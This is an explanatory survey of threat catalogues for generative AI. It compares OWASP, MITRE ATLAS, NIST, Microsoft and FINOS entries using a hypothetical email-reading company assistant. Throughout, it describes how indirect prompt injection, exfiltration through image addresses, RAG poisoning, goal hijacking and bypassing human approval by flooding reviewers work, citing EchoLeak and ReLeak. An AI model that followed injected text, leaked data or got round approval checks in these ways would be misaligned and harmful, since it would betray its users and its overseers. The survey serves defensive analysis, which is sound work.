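# Baseline threat catalogues for generative AI: prompt injection, data exfiltration and failures of retrieval-augmented generation

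## What a deployed generative system is made of and where it can go wrong

A threat catalogue is a structured list of the attacks and failures that can affect a particular kind of system. Teams treat it as the minimum to cover, checking the design and testing against every entry before release and monitoring for each one afterwards. Such lists long predate generative AI, the family of systems that produce text, code or images on request. Generative systems need their own entries mainly because they work on ordinary language, and any text that reaches one can change what it does next, regardless of who wrote the text.

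The language model, the trained program that produces the output, is only one component of a deployed generative system. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software security organisation OWASP, states this as a rule, "The model is not the system." Findings about a model's security do not automatically hold for the application around it, and changing a prompt, a document source or a tool can invalidate recent test results.

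### The parts

One hypothetical example is a company assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents, reads incoming email, and can send email and open web addresses. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot work similarly.

As Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a large language model (LLM) can only produce text. To send an email, it produces text that names the mail tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. The surrounding code, which is ordinary software that the company's developers wrote or bought, picks up that text, supplies the credentials and sends the email. Because the assistant can act only through this code, dependable limits on its actions have to be in the code too. If the code refuses to send mail outside the company, that limit holds whatever the model produces, whereas a limit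 written only in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows it.

A model's output depends on its context window, which is all the text it reads before producing that output. The window usually opens with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by tool descriptions, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and notes from memory. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) points out that changing this text redirects the model without changing its parameters, a property that developers rely on and attackers exploit. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks from LLM systems, locates the trust boundary in the code that fills the window. That code merges the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page into one flat sequence, though they deserve very different degrees of trust.

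The assistant answers from company documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the context window. Weber describes the usual pipeline. Before any question arrives, software extracts the text of each document, splits it into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding in the same way and fetches the nearest passages. The model takes no part in this search and only writes an answer from the results. In a variant called agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for and runs the searches through tool calls.

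Email and web access make the assistant an agent, a system in which a model repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides the next step in a cycle called the tool loop. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on attacks against agent memory, the loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches the platform's limit on tool calls. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the weak points of agents, also lists an exhausted budget and a refusal as stopping conditions. Agents of this kind also have a short-term memory, which holds recent steps of the current conversation, and a long-term memory, which carries notes from one conversation to the next.

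### One request from start to finish

Ines, who works in purchasing, asks the assistant what penalty the packaging supplier owes for late delivery and whether the supplier has written about this week's shipment. In the same request, she asks it to mail a summary to the warehouse.

The code first fills the context window with the system prompt and tool descriptions, written by the developers and their suppliers; notes from long-term memory, which the assistant wrote after earlier conversations; and Ines's message. At this point the system can only produce text, but prompt injection is already possible. In prompt injection, text from a less trusted source makes a model act against the instructions of the application or the user. For example, an employee could type a message designed to override the system prompt.

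The document search comes next and might return five passages. Colleagues wrote some of them, and the supplier may have written others if its proposals are on the shared drive. Retrieval fails if the search misses the contract or returns a version that has since been replaced. The search may also return passages that Ines has no right to read. The OWASP AI Exchange regards this as a structural problem because the search index rarely enforces the permissions each document had in its source system. Ines would struggle to notice any of these failures, because she sees her question but not the passages added to the context window with it. Retrieval can also fail through sabotage rather than error, since an attacker with write access to the drive could plant a passage.

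The model then produces a tool call to search the mailbox. The code runs it with Ines's access rights and pastes the messages into the window. Anyone who knows a company email address could have written those messages. This is the classic opening for indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives inside content that the system reads. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into eight stages and gives an example at almost exactly this stage. In it, an email-search tool returns a message containing a false report that the search failed and an instruction to delete a project folder as the remedy. The code treats this as a successful search result. The assistant's next action, which it can take with all of Ines's access rights, now depends partly on a stranger's text.

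One of the supplier's emails contains a link to a shipment tracker, and the model asks the code to open it. Whoever runs that site wrote the page, so it can contain another injection. Opening the page can also send data out, because a web address can contain data and the server records the address. Exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, can therefore happen at a step that looks like reading. Data can also leave through outgoing email, which is the more obvious route, or through the final answer on Ines's screen, because a chat program that loads images automatically will request any image address the answer contains.

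By now the context window holds the standing instructions, parts of a contract, a dozen emails and a web page. *AgentSys* (2026), a proposal for managing agent memory more safely, formally describes a loop in which each turn of reasoning, action and result is added to the end of the context, and the next action depends on the whole context. This growth causes long-context faults. The one clause that matters may have no effect on the answer because it sits among pages of irrelevant text. If the code trims the window to make room, it may cut that clause, or the instruction that summaries stay inside the company. The system can also retrieve old notes from memory and treat them as current.

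The last step is emailing the summary to the warehouse. Suppose the mail server accepts the message but replies too slowly, so the code reports an error. The model tries again, and the warehouse receives the summary twice, or many times if nothing limits the retries. In a tool-loop fault like this, each step looks reasonable given the one before, but repeating them causes the damage. A limit on tool calls ends the run but does not recall the messages already sent.

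### Threat, vulnerability, fault, incident and harm

Most of the vocabulary in security catalogues comes from older standards, especially those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The terms describe different stages between the possibility of harm and an actual loss.

| Term | Meaning | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could do damage through the system | A stranger can email instructions to Ines; an expired contract is still in the index |
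| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit on purpose or trigger by accident | The code sends mail to any address without asking Ines |
| Fault | A failure that needs no attacker | The assistant quotes the penalty from the expired contract |
| Incident | An event that endangers data or the service, or breaks a security policy | The assistant tries to mail a price list to the stranger |
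| Harm | The loss itself | A competitor uses the price list to win an order |

Most of these failures can happen without an attacker. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* covers any circumstance or event with the potential for adverse impact, and several definitions in its entry for *vulnerability* include both accidental triggering and intentional exploitation. The same weakness can be open to both. Someone who notices that the assistant resends mail after a slow reply can cause slow replies deliberately. Zhang and colleagues accordingly put unbounded loops in the same category as denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

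Teams still have good reason to estimate the frequency of attacks and accidents separately. Accidents occur at some rate in ordinary traffic, and teams can estimate that rate from a large enough sample. An attacker chooses the input and can keep trying new ones until one works. A failure that occurs once in a million normal requests may therefore be negligible as an accident but serious as an attack.

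The authorities differ most on what counts as an "incident". Under the broader wordings in NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident*, potential jeopardy to information or systems is enough, as is a breach of policy. *Name it to tame it*, which presents the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard". If the company's mail filter blocks the outgoing price list, the event is an incident under NIST's broader wordings but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

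Two events in Microsoft 365 Copilot show why this matters. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Copilot's chat function was found to be summarising emails with confidentiality labels, although customers' settings forbade it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* traces the cause to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. There was no attacker, and testing the model alone would not have found the error. The second event is EchoLeak, an attack that the firm Aim Security devised in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May, before the attack was published, and found no sign that anyone had used it.

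The OECD's monitor lists the Copilot bug as an incident because unauthorised access to private email violates privacy rights (OECD, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, 2026). An AI system generated that reasoning, so it deserves limited weight. EchoLeak has no known victim, so it would be a hazard under the same definitions. Yet Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Incident counts are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a weakness is, and severity scores depend on who assigns them.

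### Entry routes and consequences

EchoLeak also shows why a single event can belong to two classes. Its record in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) is titled "Information Disclosure", which is the consequence, while the summary attributes the disclosure to "Ai command injection", which is the entry route. Both labels are correct because some catalogue entries describe how an attack enters a system and others describe its effects, so an email that causes a leak counts as both injection and exfiltration. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to five of the ten risks on an OWASP list, including prompt injection, insecure handling of output and disclosure of sensitive information.

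Prompt injection and data exfiltration can each occur without the other. An injection can delete a folder or stall a service without leaking anything, which is why *Trust No AI* (2024) sorts prompt injection attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Data can also leak without an injection, as when the assistant mails the price list to the wrong person because two contacts share a surname.

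The two classes also need different fixes. The OWASP AI Exchange names three conditions for a leak by injection: the attacker can get text into the model's input, the model or a connected agent can reach sensitive data, and something in the system can send data out. The company assistant meets all three. If nothing in the system could send data out, the injected email may still change the assistant's behaviour, but the data theft would remain theoretical.

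Exits are hard to close completely in practice. *Trust No AI* recounts a February 2024 attack on Copilot that began with an email and needed the victim to click a link; Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak needed no click. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more leaks from the same product, again by email and without a click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the exits as an image address, a link to a saved file and a piece of code, which Microsoft closed on three separate dates between September and November. No exploitation is known. Over almost three years the entry route stayed the same while the exits changed, so a test that covered only the known exits would have passed Copilot shortly before each new disclosure. Teams that log the entry route and the consequence in separate fields can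 see this pattern and avoid counting one email as two events.

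## How the main threat catalogues are built and ranked

Public catalogues rarely record the entry route and the consequence in separate fields. Most are a single list, so the publisher has to decide what each item represents: a risk to the application, an attacker's technique, an attacker's goal, a way of failing, or a threat paired with its safeguards. This choice affects where a team would file an attack like EchoLeak and whether the list can include accidents.

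### What each catalogue lists

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. Its entries, in order, are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
4. Supply chain, meaning compromised models, data or components from outside suppliers
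5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, meaning uncontrolled use of computing power and money
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, meaning leaks of the system prompt and other text that users are not supposed to see
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, meaning flaws in the search layer behind RAG
10. Improper output handling, meaning that other software uses the model's output without checking it

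Prompt injection is an entry route, disclosure is a consequence and excessive agency is a property of the design. Because these categories differ in kind, one attack can fit several of them, which is how Reddy and Gujral could match EchoLeak to five of the ten entries on an earlier OWASP list.

OWASP published its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new LLM edition by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP now separates the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and have effects elsewhere. The agentic list's ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory and context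 poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Both lists apply to a company assistant that reads and sends email.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the intermediate aims of an attack, such as gaining access or getting data out. By late 2025 it listed more than sixty techniques. Analysts can describe an attack as a sequence of techniques, so they can record EchoLeak as an injection technique followed by an exfiltration technique instead of choosing between the two. ATLAS excludes accidents because it covers only what attackers do.

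NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. The March 2025 edition lists three goals for AI in general: making the system unavailable, corrupting its results, and extracting private information. For generative systems it adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets the system to produce something its developer meant to prevent. The document also sets standard terms, but it does not rank the attacks or cover accidents.

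Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, catalogues the failure modes of AI agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents version 2.0, which adds seven failure modes to the April 2025 version. The catalogue can include failures that occur without an attacker as well as those an attacker causes.

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), whose members include large banks, links threats to controls. Its *CCC Generative AI Platform Threats*, still a development version, has ten entries specific to generative AI and imports thirteen general cloud threats, such as tampering with logs. It lists the number of controls that address each of the ten. Sensitive information disclosure has four and prompt injection three, while insecure plugins, model tampering, overreliance on the model and lack of explainability have one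 each. These counts show a team where it depends on a single safeguard, but they don't measure how well any control works.

The table gives the nearest entry in each catalogue for the five classes that matter most for systems like the company assistant.

| Catalogue | Prompt injection | Data exfiltration | Attacks on and failures of retrieval | Long-context faults | Tool-loop faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
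| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Improper Output Handling | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; Data and Model Poisoning | Misinformation (effect only) | Unbounded Consumption; Excessive Agency |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Agent Goal Hijack | Tool Misuse | Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning (attacks only) | Cascading Failures |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Data Leakage; exfiltration through an agent's tools | RAG Poisoning (attacks only) | Context poisoning (attacks only) | Denial of service and cost attacks only |
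| NIST AI 100-2 | Direct prompting attacks; indirect prompt injection | Privacy goal | Integrity goal (attacks only) | No entry | Availability goal (attacks only) |
| Microsoft 2.0 | Cross-domain prompt injection; Goal Hijacking | Treated as an outcome of other failures | Knowledge base poisoning | Session Context Contamination (attacks only) | Resource exhaustion |
| FINOS | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Insecure Plugin | Data Poisoning; Unreliable Model Output | Unreliable Model Output (effect only) | Unintended Action by an agent; exhausted resources |

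Every catalogue has a clear place for prompt injection, but none has a separate entry for long-context faults, such as a contract clause dropping out of an overfull context window. OWASP and FINOS cover that failure only through its effect, a wrong answer, and the other catalogues cover only deliberate corruption of the context. The catalogues grew out of security work, where someone is usually responsible for the harm. A team that adopted any one of them as its full baseline would therefore have to add these accidental failures itself.

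### How the 2026 OWASP ranking came about

Earlier editions of the LLM list ranked risks entirely by practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of the records, or 86 per cent, had enough detail to sort. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders were concerned that one noisy year of data might override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

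Eight of the ten entries have changed rank since the 2025 edition. Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh. Supply chain, poisoning, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses each fell one place. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last.

That fall does not mean that output handling became safer. Invicti notes that the entry has broadened to include chat programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. Automatically loaded image addresses were one of the ways the ReLeak attacks got data out of Copilot. A team that addressed only the top five entries would have left that route open.

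Both the vote and the incidents supported ranking excessive agency higher. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat programs when the list began, but agents with memory, file access and permissions had become normal by 2026. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking because he thinks an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may leave it less secure. His objection is mainly about the remedy. A system can have wide freedom to repair its own code without permission to email strangers, and permissions like the latter are what allow one bad output to cause a loss.

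The vote and the incident record differed most over misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which was near the top in the incident record. OWASP, quoted by Invicti, says that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action once a decision or a tool call depends on it, and that this happens more often than voters assumed. Invicti attributes the gap to many teams still judging the risk by how people used LLMs in the past. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident counts alone.

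### The arithmetic behind first place

ReversingLabs, Invicti and the testing-tool vendor Respan (2026) all give the weights but no formula. This omission matters because the most obvious formula would not produce the published order.

If OWASP had averaged the two rankings, weighting the vote at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, the entry with the lowest score would rank first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh by incidents, so its best possible score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, the vote and incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it came second in both, it would score 2.0 and rank first. Averaging fits misinformation better, since ninth in the vote and first by incidents would give 7.0, roughly consistent with its final seventh place.

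OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, because scores preserve the size of a lead. If both measures run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning worse, prompt injection stays ahead of disclosure only when its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents, even though the vote carries most of the weight. In an invented example, injection scores 0.95 in the vote and 0.05 on incidents, while disclosure scores 0.80 and 0.45. Injection then wins narrowly, with a total of 0.725 against 0.7125.

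There may also have been a limit on how far the data could move an entry. ReversingLabs reports that the leaders think a quarter of the weight can shift an entry "by a tier" but cannot rewrite the list. If prompt injection began far enough ahead, it might have kept the lead despite a limited penalty.

The project may instead have adjusted the ranking by judgement after calculating the scores. Invicti says prompt injection ranks first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. That is hard to reconcile with ReversingLabs's account, in which the balance of weights determines every final place. If the explanation did decide the ranking, prompt injection received an exception not reported for any other entry. The vote totals and incident counts for each category would show which account is right.

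### Why the incident record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This is plausible in general, because strong defenses can keep incidents low even when the threat is serious.

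The number of injections in a database depends on more than defence, however. It is roughly the product of four quantities:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that reach the database × share of those that the classifier labels as injection

OWASP's explanation covers only the share of attempts that succeed, but a small value for any of the other three factors would produce the same low count.

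Confirming the explanation would require records of attempted injections as well as successful ones. If defences are responsible, logs from protected systems should show many blocked injections, and otherwise similar systems with weaker protection should suffer more successful ones in the same period. Injections hidden in images or audio should also succeed more often per attempt than those in ordinary text, since Invicti calls that route mostly undefended. Field counts of injections exist, but the 6,639 classified records cannot supply these comparisons because a vulnerability database does not record failed attacks.

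Strong defences are unlikely to be the only reason that so few prompt injection incidents are on public record. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet disclosure has enough recorded incidents to match its second place in the practitioners' vote. To explain the difference, defences would have to suppress injection far more effectively than leaks. But Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and Microsoft's red team found that indirect prompt injection remained its most reliable way into deployed agents. Criminals may have tried injection less often, perhaps because stolen passwords still work.

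Gaps in reporting could produce the same pattern. An assistant that follows a hostile instruction often leaves only an ordinary-looking email or web request made with a real employee's access rights. The victim may never notice the leak, or may never find the message that caused it. A vendor that fixes a product on its own servers also has less need to publish a record, because customers have no patch to install.

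The choice of databases also affects the ranking. Vulnerability databases record flaws in software, and each flaw gets one record whether attackers used it a thousand times or never. EchoLeak, for example, has a record but no known victim. Many of the 7,714 "incidents" are therefore probably hazards under the OECD's definitions. The person filing a record also tends to describe the defect that a programmer can fix, such as a program that runs generated code without checking it, and may not mention the hostile text that exploited it. Wrong answers are seldom software flaws that someone would report to a vulnerability database, so the high count for misinformation probably comes largely from the AI-harm database, whose contributors look for harmful wrong answers. The relative sizes of the two kinds of database may therefore have shaped the ranking as much as events did.

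Labelling adds a further problem. If each incident gets only one category, a classifier has to choose between route and consequence, and a record like EchoLeak's supports either choice. Suppose there are 600 leaks, 400 of which began with an injection. Sorting them by consequence puts all 600 under disclosure, while sorting them by route puts 400 under injection and 200 under disclosure. Classifier mistakes would add to this problem, as would the 1,075 records with too little detail to classify, since such records are likely to omit the cause.

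Checking the labels would take fairly little work. People could read a random sample of 400 classified records and note the entry route and the consequence separately. This would estimate the share involving injection to within about five percentage points. If that share were well above the classifier's figure, labelling would explain part of the gap. If the two figures matched, that would rule out labelling and leave defence, reporting and the choice of databases as possible explanations.

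Defences may well contribute to the low count for injection, but the published figures cannot separate their effect from other explanations. OWASP discounts this unexpectedly low count but largely accepts the unexpectedly high one for misinformation, although both come from the same records. A more cautious reading is that injection's top place rests on practitioners' judgement, and that the incident data do little to support or contradict it. A low count is not evidence that a particular team's defences work.

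Many practitioners sell or buy protection against the risks they rank. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems...* that Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. But practitioners also see attacks that never become public, which is the best argument for giving their vote so much weight.

### What a year of attacking agents added

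The 2025 version of Microsoft's catalogue relied on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. Version 2.0 draws on twelve months of red-team work against deployed agents and on changes in the products. It adds seven failure modes, and Microsoft explains why it treats each one as separate.

Two of them arise from the market in ready-made tools. In *agentic supply chain compromise*, a component from an outside supplier contains hostile instructions in ordinary language, for example in the description that tells the model what a tool does. Unlike a conventional supply chain attack, which delivers malicious code, this one leaves every program file unchanged. *MCP and plugin abuse* concerns the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools. The 2025 version's entry for compromised functions predated wide use of the standard and did not cover attacks such as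 a malicious tool server that changes how an agent uses a trusted one. Microsoft counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

*Goal hijacking* separates the attacker's objective from the means of compromise. The agent still works and its steps still look relevant to the task, but hostile instructions have changed its ultimate goal. *Inter-agent trust escalation* occurs in systems with several agents, when a compromised agent claims a role or permission it does not have and the coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking. It resembles the confused deputy problem in older software, in which a privileged program is tricked into misusing its authority, but it works through language instead of system calls.

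A *visual attack on a computer-use agent* targets an agent that operates a screen as a person would, for example with text too small for people to read or a button placed outside the visible part of the page. Microsoft found no meaningful precedent for this attack in the first version of its catalogue. In *session context contamination*, the attacker plants material early in a session that biases later steps, but no single step looks suspicious enough to trigger a control.

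The remaining addition, *capability and architecture disclosure*, covers an agent that reveals its tools, its memory interfaces or the rules for when it must ask a person. Microsoft regards a system prompt leaked from a simple chat program as mostly a reputational risk, but the same kind of leak from an agent shows an attacker how the system is built. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking for them.

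Some of the seven categories are defined by where the attack enters, others by what it achieves or which technology it needs, so they can overlap. A poisoned tool description downloaded from a public registry could count as supply chain compromise, plugin abuse and goal hijacking at once. This overlap would be a serious defect in a statistical classification, where each event should count once. It does less harm in a catalogue meant to prompt questions about a design, which is how Microsoft describes its own.

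The red-team findings support some additions better than others. Testers exploited both capability disclosure and session contamination. For the two tool-related modes, the evidence is mainly the growth in known vulnerabilities and malicious plugins. Microsoft's summary reports no comparable finding for trust escalation between agents. The failure that testers exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, which was already in the 2025 version. One way to do this was to send so many requests that people stopped reading them. Microsoft describes the frequency of this failure as "very high" but gives neither a rate nor the number of systems tested. The findings therefore show what capable attackers can do to Microsoft's test targets, but they are much weaker evidence of how common each failure is elsewhere.

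Respan reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list put instructions hidden in images under prompt injection, because OWASP thought that thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it. Microsoft, by contrast, gave visual attacks on screen-operating agents their own entry. Each choice suits its catalogue, since a ranked list of ten has little room for every variant and a separate entry reminds red teams to test the screen as well as the text.

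### A short ranked list or a full list of techniques

The main argument for a short list is that developers, lawyers and managers can all read ten entries and discuss them in the same words. Respan notes that OWASP's documents have no legal force, yet auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline, which gives even a reluctant company a reason to act. OWASP (2026) reported in its September press release that the new list was downloaded more than 10,000 times in 48 hours. A catalogue of every known technique would probably reach fewer people outside security teams.

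The ranking is the weakest part of a short list. It averages over many kinds of application, so it may not fit a particular system. Excessive agency barely concerns a chat program without tools, but it may determine whether a hostile email to the company assistant causes any loss. Ranks also depend on how the publisher divides the categories. If a category with 600 incidents is split into two of 300, both may drop several places even though the danger is the same. OWASP merges variants and Microsoft separates them, so the two would produce different rankings from the same incidents.

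Numbering by rank also means that an identifier can refer to different threats in different editions. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption in 2026. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* uses the 2025 numbers, so anyone who combines its labels with a newer report must convert them first. Respan advises recording the edition with every finding. Descriptive names are safer still, though they change too. For example, system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, and the entry now also covers tool descriptions and policy text, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP.

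A full technique list is better for describing what happened in an attack. Because ATLAS separates tactics from techniques, an investigator can record how an attacker got in and how the data got out. A tester can also turn a specific technique into a test more easily than a broad risk such as misinformation. However, most techniques will be irrelevant to any given system, the list grows every year, and it has no general order of priority. It can also give a team false confidence, because covering every technique in ATLAS does not cover accidents.

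Most teams do better to use the short list to check for missing areas and the technique list for detail where the system is exposed. Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each risk possible. The company assistant's document search exposes it to vector and embedding weaknesses, and its ability to send mail exposes it to excessive agency. If an entry has no matching feature, either it is irrelevant or someone has overlooked part of the system. If a feature does match, the team can look up the related techniques. The 2026 edition helps with this step because, Invicti reports, a single appendix now maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and specifies the version of each.

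A team should order its work by what an attacker could reach in its own system, how much damage would follow and whether anyone could undo it. OWASP's rank is a reasonable tie-breaker between risks that look equally serious, but it is a poor reason to leave number ten until last when the chat window loads images from any address the model produces.

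## What counts as prompt injection

Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list, but publishers disagree about what the term covers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined it for the problem of mixing trusted and untrusted content in one context, and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He says many people now use it for any trick that gets a chatbot to do something embarrassing.

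According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines prompt injection as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if a legitimate user supplied it. This broad definition includes many jailbreaks and some accidents. A team that wants its members to classify the same event the same way needs a narrower one.

### A formal definition

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines prompt injection as part of PIAtlas, a classification of these attacks. The context window is written as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat everything in d only as information. An attacker writes a text, x, and places it in u or in one of the segments of d.

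| Symbol | Meaning | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| C | The context | Everything the model reads before it answers Ines |
| s | The system prompt | The developers' rule that summaries stay inside the company |
| u | The user's message | Ines's request for a summary |
| d | The data segments, such as retrieved documents, tool results and memory | The contract passages, the supplier's emails and the tracking page |
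| x | The injected text | A sentence in one of the emails |
| V and k | V is the model's vocabulary of tokens, the words and pieces of words it reads; k is the number of tokens in x | A sentence of 50 tokens |
| T(C, x) | The context after the attacker has inserted x | The same window with the hostile email in it |
| R | The model's response, including any tool calls | A summary and a request to send mail |
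| O | The attacker's objective | The price list reaches a stranger |
| JUDGE(R, O) | A yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O against the instructions in force | Did the assistant try to mail the price list outside? |

The attacker is looking for the text with the best chance of success:

sup over x in V^k of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R ~ LLM(T(C, x))

Here V^k is the set of all texts of k tokens, and "sup" is the highest value that any choice of x can reach or approach. The formula uses a probability, Pr, because a model can respond differently to the same input. R is one response drawn from the model given the altered context.

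A hostile sentence is still an injection if the model ignores it, so a log should record both the attempt and whether it succeeded. JUDGE also depends on the instructions in force, so a team cannot score an injection test until it has written down what its assistant may and may not do.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and puts the attack text x in the user input u. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts x in a data segment, and the user is usually a victim. A direct attacker sees each answer and can try again immediately, while someone who hides x in an email may never learn what the assistant did with it.

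Pasted text is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. If Ines copies a stranger's email into her message, any hostile sentence in the email becomes part of u, although she did not write it. Damianakis and Psounis give text quoted inside a user's message no authority of its own. Classifying this case as indirect is more useful because Ines is the target.

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and misleading content

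A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. It is defined by this target, whereas prompt injection is defined by its method, overriding an application's or user's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of each without the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. The "grandma" trick, which wraps a forbidden request in a story about a grandmother, is a jailbreak but not an injection when someone sends it to a model with no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override. A hostile web page that makes an assistant write forbidden material for the user is both.

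Willison drew the same line earlier. His definition, preserved in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires a combination of trusted and untrusted text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, draw the line differently and count a chat jailbreak as injection if it impersonates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. Figures based on the two definitions may therefore cover different attacks.

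The difference matters when a team buys a model. Good results on jailbreak tests show that the model refuses dangerous requests. Recommending a competitor isn't dangerous, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse, and the application's developers have to test whether the model does this themselves.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or stores. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters and can affect every later conversation. An injection changes only what the model reads, though it can persist if the system saves it to memory. An attacker who plants a document in the company's shared drive poisons the document store, and if the document contains instructions for the assistant, it also delivers an indirect injection.

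Misleading content causes harm when a model relies on it as accurate while still performing its original task. One way to distinguish it from indirect injection is to ask whether the attack would still work on a model that never follows instructions in a data segment. If it would, the attack is not an injection.

### Hard cases

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score applicants. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, which is an indirect injection. Hidden praise is harder to classify. If the text only says that the applicant is brilliant, the model would still read it and might raise the score, so it works like an inflated reference. If it tells AI screeners what score to give, it is an injection, even when the applicant phrases it as an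 observation about how screeners usually rate the CV. Hiding the text suggests bad intent but does not make it an injection, since Damianakis and Psounis treat concealment from human readers as a matter of how the text is delivered.

Some websites carry a notice telling AI crawlers to leave. The owner has every right to post one, and most people would not call it an attack. But if a user asks an assistant to summarize the page and it leaves because of the notice, text in a data segment has overridden the user's request. The mechanism is the same as in an injection, without the hostile purpose. If the developers have told the assistant to respect such notices, it is following their instructions. Anyone counting injections on the web has to decide whether to include these notices, and the decision could change the total considerably.

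Suppose a retrieved page gives the wrong penalty for late delivery but contains no instruction, and the assistant repeats the error. The assistant has done what Ines asked with bad information, so this is an attack on retrieval if someone planted the page and a retrieval fault otherwise. A false statement can still be a prompt injection if its purpose is to change what the assistant does, such as a claim that company policy sends a copy of every summary to an outside auditor. EchoLeak's email similarly addressed its human recipient and presented its instructions as routine steps.

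A customer who talks a shop bot into a discount that its system prompt forbids has carried out a direct injection. The customer is a legitimate user, but the developer's rules outrank a customer's message. Asking the bot to reply in French is not an injection if the developer set English as a default rather than a requirement, because the request breaks no rule.

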